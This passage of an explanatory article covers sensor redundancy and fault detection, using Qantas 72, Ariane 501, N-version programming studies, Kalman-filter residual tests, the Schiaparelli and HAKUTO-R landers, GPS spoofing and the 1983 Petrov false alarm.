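If channels failed independently, adding two more would make the system about 30 times more reliable. If the channels share 5% of their failures, the extra two reduce the failure probability by only a third, and adding more can't bring it below 0.0005. Better channels help if the shared fraction stays the same, but the formula that assumes independence is then wrong by a factor of nearly 18.

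It is hard to know what percentage to use. After the Lufthansa incident, the BFU received analyses of how often individual vanes had wrongly sent constant values on earlier flights. The analyses used different methods that the BFU did not fully know, and the BFU was still trying to work out how likely another such incident was.

### A gap in the voting rule

On Qantas flight 72, the flight control computers acted on wrong angle-of-attack data from one source, even though the other two sources were right throughout. The Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008 with 315 people on board. Three air data inertial reference units supplied the computers with air data, such as airspeed and angle of attack, and inertial data, such as pitch. At 37,000 feet, unit 1 began to send brief wrong values, or spikes, on all its parameters. Two minutes later, the aircraft suddenly pitched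 down.

*In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, explains the rule that let the spikes through. The computers compared all three angles and used the average of angles 1 and 2 if all three were consistent. If angle 1 or angle 2 differed significantly from the others, the computers used a memorised value for 1.2 seconds.

This works well for a single spike, which is over before the 1.2 seconds run out, but it fails if a second spike arrives just as the computers return to live data. In the example below, the true angle is 2° and the faulty sensor reads 50° during each spike.

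| Time since first spike | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Angle used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 50° | 2° | 2° | 2° (memorised) |
| 0.6 s | 2° | 2° | 2° | 2° (memorised) |
| 1.2 s | 50° | 2° | 2° | 26° (average of units 1 and 2) |

An angle of 26° would mean the wing was stalling, so the computers lower the nose. Taking the middle of the three values would have given 2° every time. That rule wouldn't have solved Lufthansa's problem, though, because with two vanes stuck at 4.2° and 4.6°, the middle value always stays within that range.

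The command to pitch down lasted less than two seconds. The aircraft lost 650 feet, and almost everyone who wasn't strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

The spikes were a silent failure. Unit 1 flagged its inertial data as invalid but its air data as valid, and the crew received no relevant fault message. The ATSB found that the unit had probably attached one parameter's label to another's value, so a correct value for some other quantity could be sent as an angle of attack. The unit's self-tests covered almost every potential problem, but none was designed to catch this one. The ATSB could not establish what triggered the fault.

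This was the only time the gap had caused a pitch-down in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340. That rate was within the certification limit for an event of this severity. Airbus had developed the system in 1991 and 1992 using peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations, but none of them exposed the gap.

The flight hours give a good idea of how rare the accident was, but they are weak evidence that the rule could handle repeated spikes, because such spikes almost never occurred in those hours. The reference units had developed this fault only three times in more than 128 million hours of operation, twice in the same unit, and one of the three led to an upset. Airbus has since redesigned the rule.

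### Two units with the same software

The Ariane 5 rocket used a backup instead of a vote. It carried two inertial reference units, which measured its attitude and movement, and the main computer would switch to the second if the first failed. Both had the same hardware and software. Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reconstructs what happened on the rocket's maiden flight on 4 June 1996:

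1. After lift-off, both units were still running a routine that aligned them on the launch pad and had no purpose in flight. Engineers had kept it from Ariane 4, where it allowed a quick restart after a late hold in the countdown.
2. The routine calculated a number related to horizontal velocity. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, and the number became too large for the 16-bit format into which the software converted it. That format holds whole numbers only up to 32,767.
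3. The conversion caused an error in the backup unit. The specification required a unit to report any such error and shut down its processor, so the backup stopped.
4. The active unit stopped for the same reason within one data cycle, a period of 72 milliseconds. The main computer had nothing to switch to.
5. The active unit sent a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles to their extreme positions.
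6. The rocket turned so sharply that its angle of attack exceeded 20°. About 39 seconds into the flight it began to break up, which triggered its self-destruct system.

The engineers had identified seven variables that might cause this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the processor's workload. They reasoned that these values either had physical limits or had a large safety margin, but this was wrong for the horizontal value.

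Shutting down a unit makes sense if its hardware has failed at random, because the other unit is probably healthy. Here, both units had healthy hardware and ran into the same design fault. A third identical unit would have stopped too, so a vote would not have saved the rocket. *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, from the European Space Agency (ESA), includes a rule that no sensor should stop sending its best available data. ESA accepted this, and its *Ariane 501* (1996) lists a change to the units so that detecting a fault would no longer shut down the processor.

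### Do separately written programs fail separately?

N-version programming is a way to avoid identical software faults by having several teams write the same program independently and taking a vote among their programs' outputs. Early calculations of its benefits assumed that the versions would fail independently. The best-known test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

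Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program decided from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, and had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they had tested heavily.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, while independent failures would have produced only about 127. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

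Some programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180° as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, rather than to the specification. About half of the faults they found involved two or more programs.

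In 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from five vendors, which wrote 69 programs from the same specification in three languages. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) compares the two sets of results:

| Programs | Expected joint failures if independent | Actual joint failures |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| Coding agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
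| Coding agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| Coding agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs had lower error rates than the students', but in Pascal and Rust the number of joint failures was about 70 times what would be expected if the programs failed independently. Changing the programming language made little difference to the number of joint failures. These results come from only one small problem, so they may not apply to larger programs.

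The 1986 result was disputed by Algirdas Avižienis, who helped write the standard definitions of fault, error and failure, and by former students of his. They argued that Knight and Leveson had used a casual development process, and that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a NASA-led study had used a development method close to the one their critics favoured and had also found that failures were not independent. They pointed out that they had never claimed that N-version programming doesn't work.

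Their own data suggest that it does help. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, averaged the results for every possible trio of the 27 programs. A single program failed on about 0.07% of inputs and a two-out-of-three vote on about 0.0037%, 19 times less often. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the vote would have failed roughly 650 times less often than a single program.

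The benefit of voting is hard to predict for a new system, so a designer can't assume that the factor of 19 will apply. Littlewood and colleagues also examined a later experiment with 20 programs, in which researchers simulated sensor failures. Voting reduced the failure rate by a factor of 2 to 64, depending on the state of the simulated sensors. Better programs tended to gain less from voting in this experiment, whereas they tended to gain more in the 1986 data.

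Separate programs are probably most useful where a disagreement can trigger a safe stop, as with the factory press and its two guard sensors. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red if its two programs gave different results.

It is unclear whether separate teams would have saved Ariane 5. The project partners had agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the specification for the inertial units. A second team might have protected the conversion anyway, but it would have known no more about the higher speeds than the first team did.

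### When the computer itself is corrupted

Voting on sensor data can't correct an error that arises later, in the computer that turns the data into commands. This may be what happened on JetBlue flight 1230, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark on 30 October 2025. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's account, republished by the independent site NTSB Reports (2025), the aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when it pitched unexpectedly and lost about 100 feet. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers received minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

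The A320 has two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) that help control its pitch and roll. JetBlue reported a pitch fault in ELAC 2 and replaced the computer. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes an early NTSB statement that the descent lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it and "likely occurred during an ELAC switch change".

On 28 November, Airbus warned that one version of the ELAC, running L104 software, was vulnerable to solar flares. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overstress the aircraft's structure. EASA ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, but allowed a few positioning flights without passengers first. For most aircraft, this meant going back to the previous software, L103+.

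The recall covered about 6,000 jets. Most needed only a simple update, but about 1,000 older ones needed new hardware, according to unnamed sources cited in Kammel and Philip (2025), *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident*. By 1 December, fewer than 100 jets still needed a fix, according to *Single Event Upset*, an article from SIDC, a Belgian solar research centre.

The cause is less certain than the recall might suggest. SIDC reports that Airbus tested possible explanations on a simulator connected to real aircraft parts and ruled out all but a single-event upset, in which a high-energy particle strikes a chip and changes a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse. This reasoning by elimination depends on Airbus having thought of every other possible cause.

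Airbus and SIDC also disagree about where the particle would have come from. Airbus referred to "intense solar radiation", but SIDC notes that no solar proton event was in progress that day and considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more likely. A powerful solar storm raised radiation at flight altitudes to nearly ten times its normal level on 11 November, but that was after the incident. The source affects when aircraft are most at risk, because solar storms are occasional and observatories can detect them, while cosmic rays arrive all the time.

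SIDC contrasts the case with Qantas 72, where it says investigators considered a particle strike extremely unlikely. But the ATSB itself found most other triggers unlikely, and said it had too little evidence to determine whether a particle was involved.

The NTSB has not endorsed either theory about JetBlue, and its published account doesn't mention radiation. The NTSB reports that an Airbus assessment identified the ELAC's software design as "a possible contributing factor", and that the investigation is continuing. The particle strike is still an inference, but the pitch-down, the injuries and the return to the older software are established.

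If a particle did strike, it is still unclear why the aircraft's other defences didn't catch the error. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) explains that aircraft normally rely on redundant channels to outvote a corrupted one. Software can add protection. On the Airbus A380's landing gear system, for example, Daniels and colleagues stored three copies of each critical value, one with every bit reversed, so that the program could detect a damaged copy and restore it from another.

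Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that the other channels did not cross-check, and that its software lacked enough protection of this kind. Daniels calls this a guess because Airbus had not released the details. If it is right, the corrupted value reached the elevators without a vote.

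## Can a machine detect a false reading without a second copy of the sensor?

Identical sensors can fail together because they share the same weather, software or design. A machine can avoid some of this risk by checking a sensor against a different kind of evidence. For example, the boiler controller with the thermometer stuck at 17 °C has a log showing that the boiler has been on for hours, and even a crude model of the house predicts that the room should be several degrees warmer by now. Either the thermometer is faulty or something about the house has changed, such as a window being opened.

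A machine can check a sensor's reading against a calculated value, a method engineers call analytical redundancy. The calculation may use physical laws, the commands sent to the actuators and measurements of other quantities. This method often needs no extra hardware, but it needs a model, which can also be wrong.

### Predict, compare, correct

The standard tool for this is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. It keeps a running estimate of the machine's state together with a measure of how uncertain that estimate is, and it repeats three steps:

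1. It predicts the new state from the old one and the latest commands. The uncertainty grows, because wind and other disturbances also move the machine.
2. It compares the sensor's reading with the reading that the prediction implies. The difference is the residual.
3. It corrects the estimate by a fraction of the residual. The fraction is large if the prediction is uncertain and small if the sensor is noisy.

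For example, a drone estimates its altitude as 100 m, with a standard deviation of 2.4 m, and is commanded to descend at 2 m/s. Gusts add uncertainty with a standard deviation of 3.2 m each second, and the altimeter's own noise has a standard deviation of 3 m. One second later, the altimeter reads 103 m. These uncertainties are combined by adding their variances, which are the squares of the standard deviations.

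| Quantity | General formula | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted state | *x*⁻ = *Ax* + *Bu* | 100 − 2 = 98 m |
| Its variance | *P*⁻ = *APA*ᵀ + *Q* | 5.76 + 10.24 = 16 m² |
| Residual | *r* = *y* − *Cx*⁻ | 103 − 98 = 5 m |
| Expected variance of the residual | *S* = *CP*⁻*C*ᵀ + *R* | 16 + 9 = 25 m² |
| Correction fraction, or gain | *K* = *P*⁻*C*ᵀ*S*⁻¹ | 16 / 25 = 0.64 |
| Corrected state | *x* = *x*⁻ + *Kr* | 98 + 0.64 × 5 = 101.2 m |
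| Its variance | *P* = (*I* − *KC*)*P*⁻ | 0.36 × 16 = 5.76 m² |

*A* describes how the state changes on its own, *B* describes how the commands *u* affect it, and *C* describes what the sensor measures. *Q* is the variance that disturbances add, *R* is the sensor's noise variance, and *I* is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1.

A filter's prediction and correction steps don't have to run at the same rate. In the drone that Gammelli and colleagues describe, inertial readings may arrive 1,000 times a second and camera frames about 30 times, so a filter can make many predictions between camera-based corrections.

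### When to reject a reading

The drone's residual should have a standard deviation of 5 m, the square root of *S*, so a residual of 5 m is unremarkable. To turn this into a rule, the filter calculates

*d*² = *r*ᵀ*S*⁻¹*r*,

which for a single reading is just *r*²/*S*. If the model is right and all the errors follow bell curves, *d*² follows a chi-square distribution, whose shape depends only on how many readings the filter tests together. A threshold of 10.83 rejects one good reading in 1,000. For three readings tested together, the threshold for the same false-alarm rate is 16.27.

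The reading of 103 m gives *d*² = 25/25 = 1, so the filter accepts it. A reading of 118 m would give 400/25 = 16, so the filter would reject it and keep the prediction of 98 m. Here, the test rejects any reading more than about 16.5 m from the prediction.

When the filter rejects a reading, it makes no correction, so its uncertainty keeps growing. One second later the limit is 19.5 m, and it continues to widen until the filter accepts a reading again. The filter can therefore resume using a sensor it wrongly rejected, provided that the designer hasn't made the rejection permanent and that the filter's estimate of its own uncertainty is realistic.

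### Finding the faulty sensor

A large residual shows that a sensor's reading conflicts with the prediction, but the fault could be in the sensor or in anything used to make the prediction, including other sensors. To find the faulty sensor, a machine can run several filters, each of which leaves out a different sensor. For example, a car that measures its speed with wheel sensors, satellite positioning and a camera that tracks the road surface could run three filters, each leaving out one of these sources.

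| Faulty source | Residuals without the wheels | Residuals without the satellites | Residuals without the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel sensors | Small | Large | Large |
| Satellite positioning | Large | Small | Large |
| Camera | Large | Large | Small |

Only the filter that leaves out the faulty source has consistent data. With three direct measurements of speed, this amounts to a vote, but the method also works for sensors that measure different quantities. To withstand one bad sensor of any kind, the machine must be able to recover its state after losing any two sensors, a limit that Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi proved for falsified sensors.

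The bank identifies the measurement that doesn't fit the model, but that measurement doesn't always come from a broken sensor. When the wheels spin on ice, for example, it would flag the wheel sensors even though they are working correctly.

Satellite-navigation receivers in aircraft use the same idea to check one satellite against the rest, a method called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring. The receiver works out its distance from each satellite from the signal's travel time. It has four unknowns: three coordinates and the error of its own clock. The number of satellites then determines what it can check:

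- With four satellites, some position and clock error will normally fit the readings exactly, even if one of them is false.
- With five, one equation is left over. A false reading usually makes the five inconsistent, but the receiver can't tell which satellite caused it.
- With six, the receiver can leave out each satellite in turn. If only one group of five is consistent, the satellite missing from that group is the suspect.

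The test statistic is the sum of the squared residuals, each divided by its variance. With *n* satellites, it follows a chi-square distribution with *n* − 4 degrees of freedom. Some faults are hard to detect because the satellites' geometry allows most of the error to shift the calculated position instead of increasing the residuals. The receiver therefore also calculates how large a position error could go undetected. If this exceeds the limit for the current phase of flight, the receiver warns the crew that it can't verify the position, even if every satellite is working correctly.

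### Boeing's enhanced angle-of-attack system

The Boeing 737's two vanes can show that one of them is wrong but not which. After the two fatal 737 MAX accidents of 2018 and 2019, Boeing developed an enhanced angle-of-attack system that keeps two vanes and checks each one against how a working vane should behave. It has five software monitors, and Boeing describes three of them:

- As the aircraft pitches up at takeoff, a vane should briefly rotate to a high value.
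- Once the aircraft has gained enough speed after takeoff, the airflow should push the vane back to near zero.
- A vane hit by a bird can swing to a very high value and lose the electric current that keeps it free of ice.

These checks can settle some disagreements that comparing the vanes can't. If one vane reads 5° and the other 20° when the aircraft has just taken off and built up speed, the 20° reading is suspect. The bird-strike monitor measures an electric current, which reveals damage that the angle alone might not.

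When a monitor finds a fault, the software blocks the vane's data or replaces it with a default value to keep the fault from corrupting other calculations. The pilots' displays show "AOA FAIL" and which vane is affected. If the monitors don't detect a fault, the crew can pull a switch to stop the stick shaker, the stall warning that vibrates the control column.

Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records from the 737 MAX and its predecessor, the 737 NG, for angle-of-attack sensor failures. They say the new monitors would have caught every one. Test pilots also simulated failures in flight, and the monitors caught those too.

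This is good evidence about the kinds of failure that have already happened, but weaker evidence about new ones. Boeing doesn't give the number of failures, so it's hard to judge how much catching them all proves. If there were 100 independent failures, monitors that miss up to about 3% of failures could still plausibly have caught every one. Boeing also gives no false-alarm rate for healthy vanes. The three monitors it describes might not catch a vane that works at takeoff and then freezes at an ordinary angle during the climb, as two did on Lufthansa flight 1829, though Boeing's other two monitors may.

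A third vane would have been the more familiar solution. FlightGlobal reported in 2021 that the European regulator, EASA, had asked Boeing to consider one, and that Boeing decided against it after a feasibility study. EASA accepted the decision because it found that a third sensor was not formally required for an acceptable level of safety, and because installing one in the 737's old architecture of separate systems would have been a major engineering effort. Boeing had also shown that its proposed monitors, together with a manual switch for choosing the source of air data, were sound. EASA acknowledged that the aircraft might lose some functions of its speed-trim system after a failure.

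A US law passed in 2022 extends the changes to the whole 737 MAX fleet, with deadlines that run from the approval of the 737-10, the largest model. According to the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), starting one year after that approval, the agency may not issue an airworthiness certificate for a new 737 MAX without the changes. After three years, airlines may not operate any 737 MAX without them. The law also requires a way to silence stall and overspeed warnings.

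The FAA approved the 737-10 on 20 October 2026, and Boeing expects deliveries to begin in 2027 (KJZZ, *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max*, 2026). The approval date puts the deadlines in October 2027 and October 2029 (AVweb, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). European and Canadian approval was still pending at the time. Boeing's Mike Sinnett expected both in "probably a couple months" (*FAA certifies Boeing's 737 MAX 10, clearing way for deliveries*, 2026).

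Until the retrofit is complete, airlines may have 737 MAXs both with and without the new system. A draft revision of the FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Report* finds the lowest of five training levels sufficient for the system. The board evaluated the system in a Boeing simulator in May and June 2026, but it did not evaluate what pilots need when they switch from an aircraft with the system to one without it.

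### Schiaparelli accepts an impossible altitude

Spacecraft landing on other worlds depend heavily on analytical redundancy because they have little room for spare sensors and no pilot. The European Space Agency's Schiaparelli lander reached Mars on 19 October 2016 with an inertial measurement unit to track its rotation and acceleration, and a radar to measure its distance from the ground.

The trouble began when the parachute inflated and the lander swung faster than the designers had expected. Aboudan, Colombatti and colleagues (2018), in *ExoMars 2016 Schiaparelli Module Trajectory and Atmospheric Profiles Reconstruction*, found that one gyroscope passed its limit of about 187.5° per second and stayed saturated for a second. The inquiry's timeline, which West East Space reproduces, gives the sequence that followed:

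1. The inertial unit raised a flag to mark the saturation. While the flag was up, the guidance software assumed a constant rotation at the limit, although the lander was really swinging back and forth. The estimated attitude ended up wrong by about 165°, which is almost upside down.
2. The radar switched on and measured correct distances. To get the altitude, the software multiplied each distance by the cosine of the lander's estimated tilt. The cosine of 165° is −0.97, so a distance of 4 km straight down would have become an altitude of about −3.9 km.
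3. A consistency check compared the radar and inertial data and failed for more than five seconds. The software then used the radar anyway, because the lander couldn't land without it.
4. The negative altitude was below the height for releasing the parachute, so the lander released it.
5. The thrusters were meant to stop once the lander's combined energy of height and motion fell below a threshold. At 3.6 km below ground, the height term on Mars is about −13,000 joules per kilogram, while even a speed of 100 m/s adds only 5,000. The software switched the thrusters off after three seconds.

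The planned burn was 30 seconds, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. The lander fell from about 3.7 km and hit the ground at roughly 540 km/h.

The residual test found a real conflict. Spaceflight101's *Weak Simulations, Inadequate Software & Mismanagement caused Schiaparelli Crash Landing* explains that the designers had considered only faults in the radar and treated the inertial solution as free of errors. The software therefore never checked whether the attitude estimate was plausible, even though a lander hanging from a parachute can't be upside down or underground.

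The engineers had also expected the saturation flag to last 15 milliseconds, but nobody measured its duration when accepting the unit. At 187.5° per second, 15 milliseconds of false rotation adds less than 3°. According to the BBC's *Schiaparelli*, the inquiry's members thought the lander could still have landed safely after the attitude error with other checks.

### HAKUTO-R rejects a true one

HAKUTO-R Mission 1, a lander built by the Japanese company ispace, had a test that could exclude its height sensor, a laser rangefinder. On 26 April 2023, Japanese time, it was descending towards a site inside the Moon's Atlas crater. SpaceNews reports that the altitude calculated from its inertial unit had converged with the rangefinder's measurements. When the lander then passed over the crater's rim, the ground dropped by about 3 km, and the rangefinder correctly measured the increase in height.

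According to ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023), the software attributed the discrepancy to a faulty sensor and blocked the rangefinder's data from then on. The lander slowed to less than 1 m/s, and its estimated altitude reached zero while it was still about 5 km up. It continued to descend slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then fell. The cliff accounts for only about 3 km of the error. The rest may have come from lower ground beyond the rim or from drift in the inertial estimate, but ispace's account doesn't explain it.

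The company hasn't published the filter's settings, but illustrative figures show how such a test behaves. Let the predicted altitude have a standard deviation of 100 m and the rangefinder one of 20 m. The residual's expected variance is 100² + 20² = 10,400 m², so its standard deviation is about 102 m. The jump of 3,000 m is more than 29 times that, and

*d*² = 3,000² / 10,400 ≈ 865,

against a threshold of 10.83. If the model were right, noise would produce so large a residual less than once in 10¹⁸⁹ readings.

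That number only rules out ordinary noise around a correct model. It doesn't establish that the rangefinder had failed, and a false model explains the jump much better than a fault does. On a route across a 3 km cliff, a healthy rangefinder was certain to show a jump of about that size. A fault was unlikely, and would have matched the cliff only by coincidence.

The designer could widen the test to allow for hills and cliffs, or give the model a map of the terrain. The table compares these options using the same noise figures as before.

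| What the model assumes about the ground | Expected spread of the residual | *d*² at the rim | Rangefinder error that could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 102 m | 865, rejected | Up to 336 m |
| Unknown height, standard deviation 1,000 m | 1,005 m | 8.9, accepted | Up to 3,300 m |
| Mapped height, standard deviation 150 m | 181 m | About 0, accepted | Up to 597 m |

The wider test accepts the cliff but would also accept a rangefinder that was wrong by 3 km. A check against the map handles both cases better because the map predicts the jump. The check still needs some tolerance near the rim, where a small error in horizontal position would misplace the cliff for a few seconds.

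Rejecting the sensor permanently made the mistake much worse. A healthy rangefinder's later readings would have kept changing in step with the lander's motion and the ground below, which would be unlikely with a broken one. The missing touchdown was another clue, because a lander descending at 1 m/s from an altitude of zero should touch the ground almost at once.

The model was faulty partly because ispace moved the landing site after the mission's critical design review in February 2021, and its simulations did not adequately cover the new route. The earlier site was on a plain. Mehta writes in *Moon Monday #129* that ispace chose the crater site only a month before the launch in December 2022.

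Schiaparelli's software forced the height sensor's data into its estimate, while HAKUTO-R's excluded it. The height sensor was right in both cases, but neither lander's software treated its own estimate as possibly wrong.

### What residuals miss

A residual test can also miss a fault. Slow drift is the clearest case, because the filter's estimate follows it. If the drone's altimeter starts to drift upwards by 0.1 m every second, each correction raises the estimate too, and the average residual settles at 0.1/0.64, or about 0.16 m, which is tiny compared with the normal spread of 5 m. After ten minutes the estimate is about 60 m too high, although no single reading has looked unusual.

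Averaging the residuals helps, but slowly. The drone would need about three hours of data for the average to stand out as clearly as a single reading at the threshold of 10.83, and by then the error would exceed a kilometre. A second kind of altitude measurement that drifts differently would reveal the problem much sooner.

Residuals also miss faults whose readings look normal. In a steady cruise, a healthy vane reads almost the same angle for minutes at a time, and so does a frozen one. The fault shows only when the aircraft does something that should move the vane. Boeing probably chose takeoff for two of its monitors because it happens on every flight and a working vane must respond to it. Similarly, a stuck altimeter on a hovering drone is easier to find if the drone climbs a few metres.

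The hardest false readings to detect are those deliberately made to agree with the model. An integrity check on navigation satellites can expose one false signal because it conflicts with the others. But if an attacker imitates all the satellites together, the false signals can agree on a false position, and the residuals stay small. Engineers call this imitation spoofing, as distinct from jamming, which drowns out the real signals.

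### False satellite signals in the air

Spoofing has become a routine problem for airlines near conflict zones. Hunt (2026), in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, cites an estimate by the researcher Benoit Figuet that GPS interference, which includes jamming as well as spoofing, affects around 900 flights a day. For spoofing alone, OBOZ.UA's *Цифрова пастка*, which summarises an article in *The Telegraph*, gives 27 affected flights on 1 August 2023, 1,394 on the same date in 2024, 806 in 2025 and 1,444 in 2026. The rise since 2023 is too large to dismiss, but the dip in 2025 may mean little because each figure covers only one day.

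Finland received 1,704 reports of interference in 2025 and 421 in the first two months of 2026, according to Mondo's *Mape postaju čista fikcija* (2026), which cites CNN. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 50% higher than in 2025. The reports cover interference in general, and changes in how readily pilots report it could affect the count.

An aircraft's best defence is to compare the satellite position with something the false signals can't affect. Inertial navigation uses no outside signals, and ground-based radio stations provide another independent check. This comparison should easily catch crude spoofing. OBOZ.UA mentions an aircraft over Poland whose satellite position jumped to Lima, more than 10,000 km away. Most spoofing of airliners is a side effect of military defences against drones, so the false signals are usually not matched to the airliner's motion.

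A false satellite position is harder to catch if it drifts slowly from the true one. An airliner's inertial position typically drifts by about a nautical mile an hour, so comparing the two positions can't expose a falsification that stays within that margin. The comparison also requires the inertial system to be independent of the satellite data. Many navigation systems use a Kalman filter to correct inertial drift with satellite data, and a filter that has accepted false positions for an hour no longer provides a reliable reference. A defender can keep a separate inertial solution without satellite corrections and check it against ground stations where available.

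A false GPS position can still affect other aircraft systems after it is detected. Hunt explains that GPS also feeds clocks, weather radar and the ground proximity warning system, which may issue a pull-up warning at a safe height. Some pilots silence these warnings and disconnect the clocks from GPS by hand. Ron Hay, president of the international pilots' federation, fears that crews will stop trusting the warnings. Corrupted data can also remain in memory, and Mondo reports that experts recommend resetting all systems after each affected flight.

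*Aviation Cybersecurity* (September 2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the aviation regulator, the FAA, had identified spoofing and jamming as threats but had not finished assessing the risks and how to reduce them. The FAA also had no defined way to detect all such threats in real time.

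## What should a machine do once it knows its sensors disagree?

A machine that detects a conflict between its sensors must still act immediately. An aircraft whose satellite and inertial positions differ by 50 km still needs a heading, and a boiler controller with two conflicting thermometers must still decide whether to run the boiler. The table lists the main options.

| Response | When it works | Main risk |
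|---|---|---|
| Mask the fault | The healthy sensors outnumber the faulty ones | The majority is wrong |
| Hold the last good value | The fault is brief and the quantity changes slowly | The value goes out of date |
| Gather more evidence | There is time to wait | The delay does harm |
| Enter a degraded mode | The machine can work with fewer inputs | It loses some of its protections |
| Go to a safe state | Such a state exists and is within reach | The machine picks the wrong state |
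| Hand over to a person | The person has time and good information | The person is surprised or misled |

How long a machine can safely keep using an old reading depends on how fast the quantity changes. If a living room cools by 1 °C an hour, a ten-minute-old temperature is still right to within about 0.2 °C. The distance to a car ahead can be wrong by several metres within half a second. Returning to live readings also carries a risk. On Qantas flight 72, a second spike in the sensor data arrived just as the computers stopped using the angle of attack they had memorised.

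Stopping is the usual safe state for a train. The rails keep it on course, the signals keep other trains out of its stretch of track, and a stopped train doesn't need speed data. A train on fire in a tunnel is an exception. An aircraft in the air can't stop, because its wings need airspeed to produce lift. At a given angle of attack, lift is proportional to the square of airspeed, and raising the angle can make up for lost speed only until the wing stalls. An aircraft with bad airspeed data therefore has to keep flying with whatever other information it has.

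### When is an alarm worth acting on?

Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is true. Acting on a false alarm costs *L*_false, and ignoring a true one costs *L*_miss, both compared with making the right choice. The expected loss from acting is (1 − *p*)*L*_false and the expected loss from not acting is *pL*_miss. Acting is better when

(1 − *p*)*L*_false < *pL*_miss,

which rearranges to

*p* > *L*_false / (*L*_false + *L*_miss).

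Suppose a car's radar detects something stationary in the road ahead, and failing to brake for a stopped car is 49 times as bad as braking hard for nothing. The car should brake if the probability *p* that the object is a stopped car is above 1/50, or 2%. If a false warning chime is a twentieth as bad as braking for nothing, and the driver would respond to a true one, the car should sound the chime if *p* is above about 0.1%.

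The harder part is estimating *p*. Most stationary things that a radar detects on a motorway are signs, bridges and barriers. Suppose that only 100 in a million are stopped cars in the lane ahead, and that the detector flags 99% of those cars and 1% of everything else. It will flag 99 cars and 9,999 other objects, so an alarm is true with probability 99/10,098, or just under 1%. This is an application of Bayes' rule:

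*p* = *πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*),

where *π* is the probability of a stopped car before the alarm, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. The alarm has made a stopped car 98 times more likely, but that isn't enough to justify braking. It is enough for the chime.

A second kind of sensor can change the decision. If a camera recognises 90% of the flagged cars and mistakes 1% of the other flagged objects for cars, about 89 cars and 100 other objects pass both tests. The probability that an object passing both tests is a car is now 47%, and the vehicle should brake. This assumes that the camera is no more likely to make a mistake on objects that the radar got wrong.

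Without more evidence, the car's best option is the action with the smaller expected loss, which here is 0.0098 × 49, or about half the loss from one false braking. Even a perfect camera couldn't reduce the expected loss by more than that, so the car should wait for the camera only if the delay adds a smaller expected loss than that.

### The Soviet missile warning of 1983

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, was monitoring satellite data for signs of an American attack. The computer reported one missile launch, then four more. According to RFE/RL, he had orders to pass the warning up the chain of command. He decided it was a false alarm.

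According to Physics Today, Petrov judged the alarm false mainly because it showed so few missiles, whereas a real first strike would have been a barrage meant to cripple the country. "When people start a war they don't start it with only five missiles", he said later, in an account kept by the National Security Archive. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new, and the ground radars showed nothing.

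Bayes' rule shows how much each of these reasons could change the probability that the attack is real. The figures below are invented for illustration and assume that the pieces of evidence are independent of each other once we know whether the attack is real.

| Evidence | Its probability if the attack is real | Its probability if there is no attack | Probability of an attack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
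| Before the warning | – | – | 0.01% |
| The satellite system raises an alarm | 99% | 0.1% | 9% |
| It shows only five missiles | 1% | 50% | 0.2% |
| Ground radars see nothing | 5% | 100% | 0.01% |

The radars detected no missiles, but this was weak evidence against an attack at first, because they could only detect missiles that had risen above the horizon. It became strong evidence some minutes later. According to the National Security Archive's account, Petrov could relax only when the missiles should already have landed, after about 23 minutes.

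The decision rule also depends on how bad each mistake would be. A counterstrike on a false alarm would have started a nuclear war, while a counterstrike on a true one would not have stopped the missiles already in flight. If acting wrongly is at least as bad as failing to act, a counterstrike requires at least a 50% probability of a real attack, and the 9% from the satellite alarm alone is well below that. A military planner might consider failing to respond the worse mistake, because a country known to hesitate invites attack, but would have to consider it about 500 times worse than starting a nuclear war by mistake to justify acting at 0.2%.

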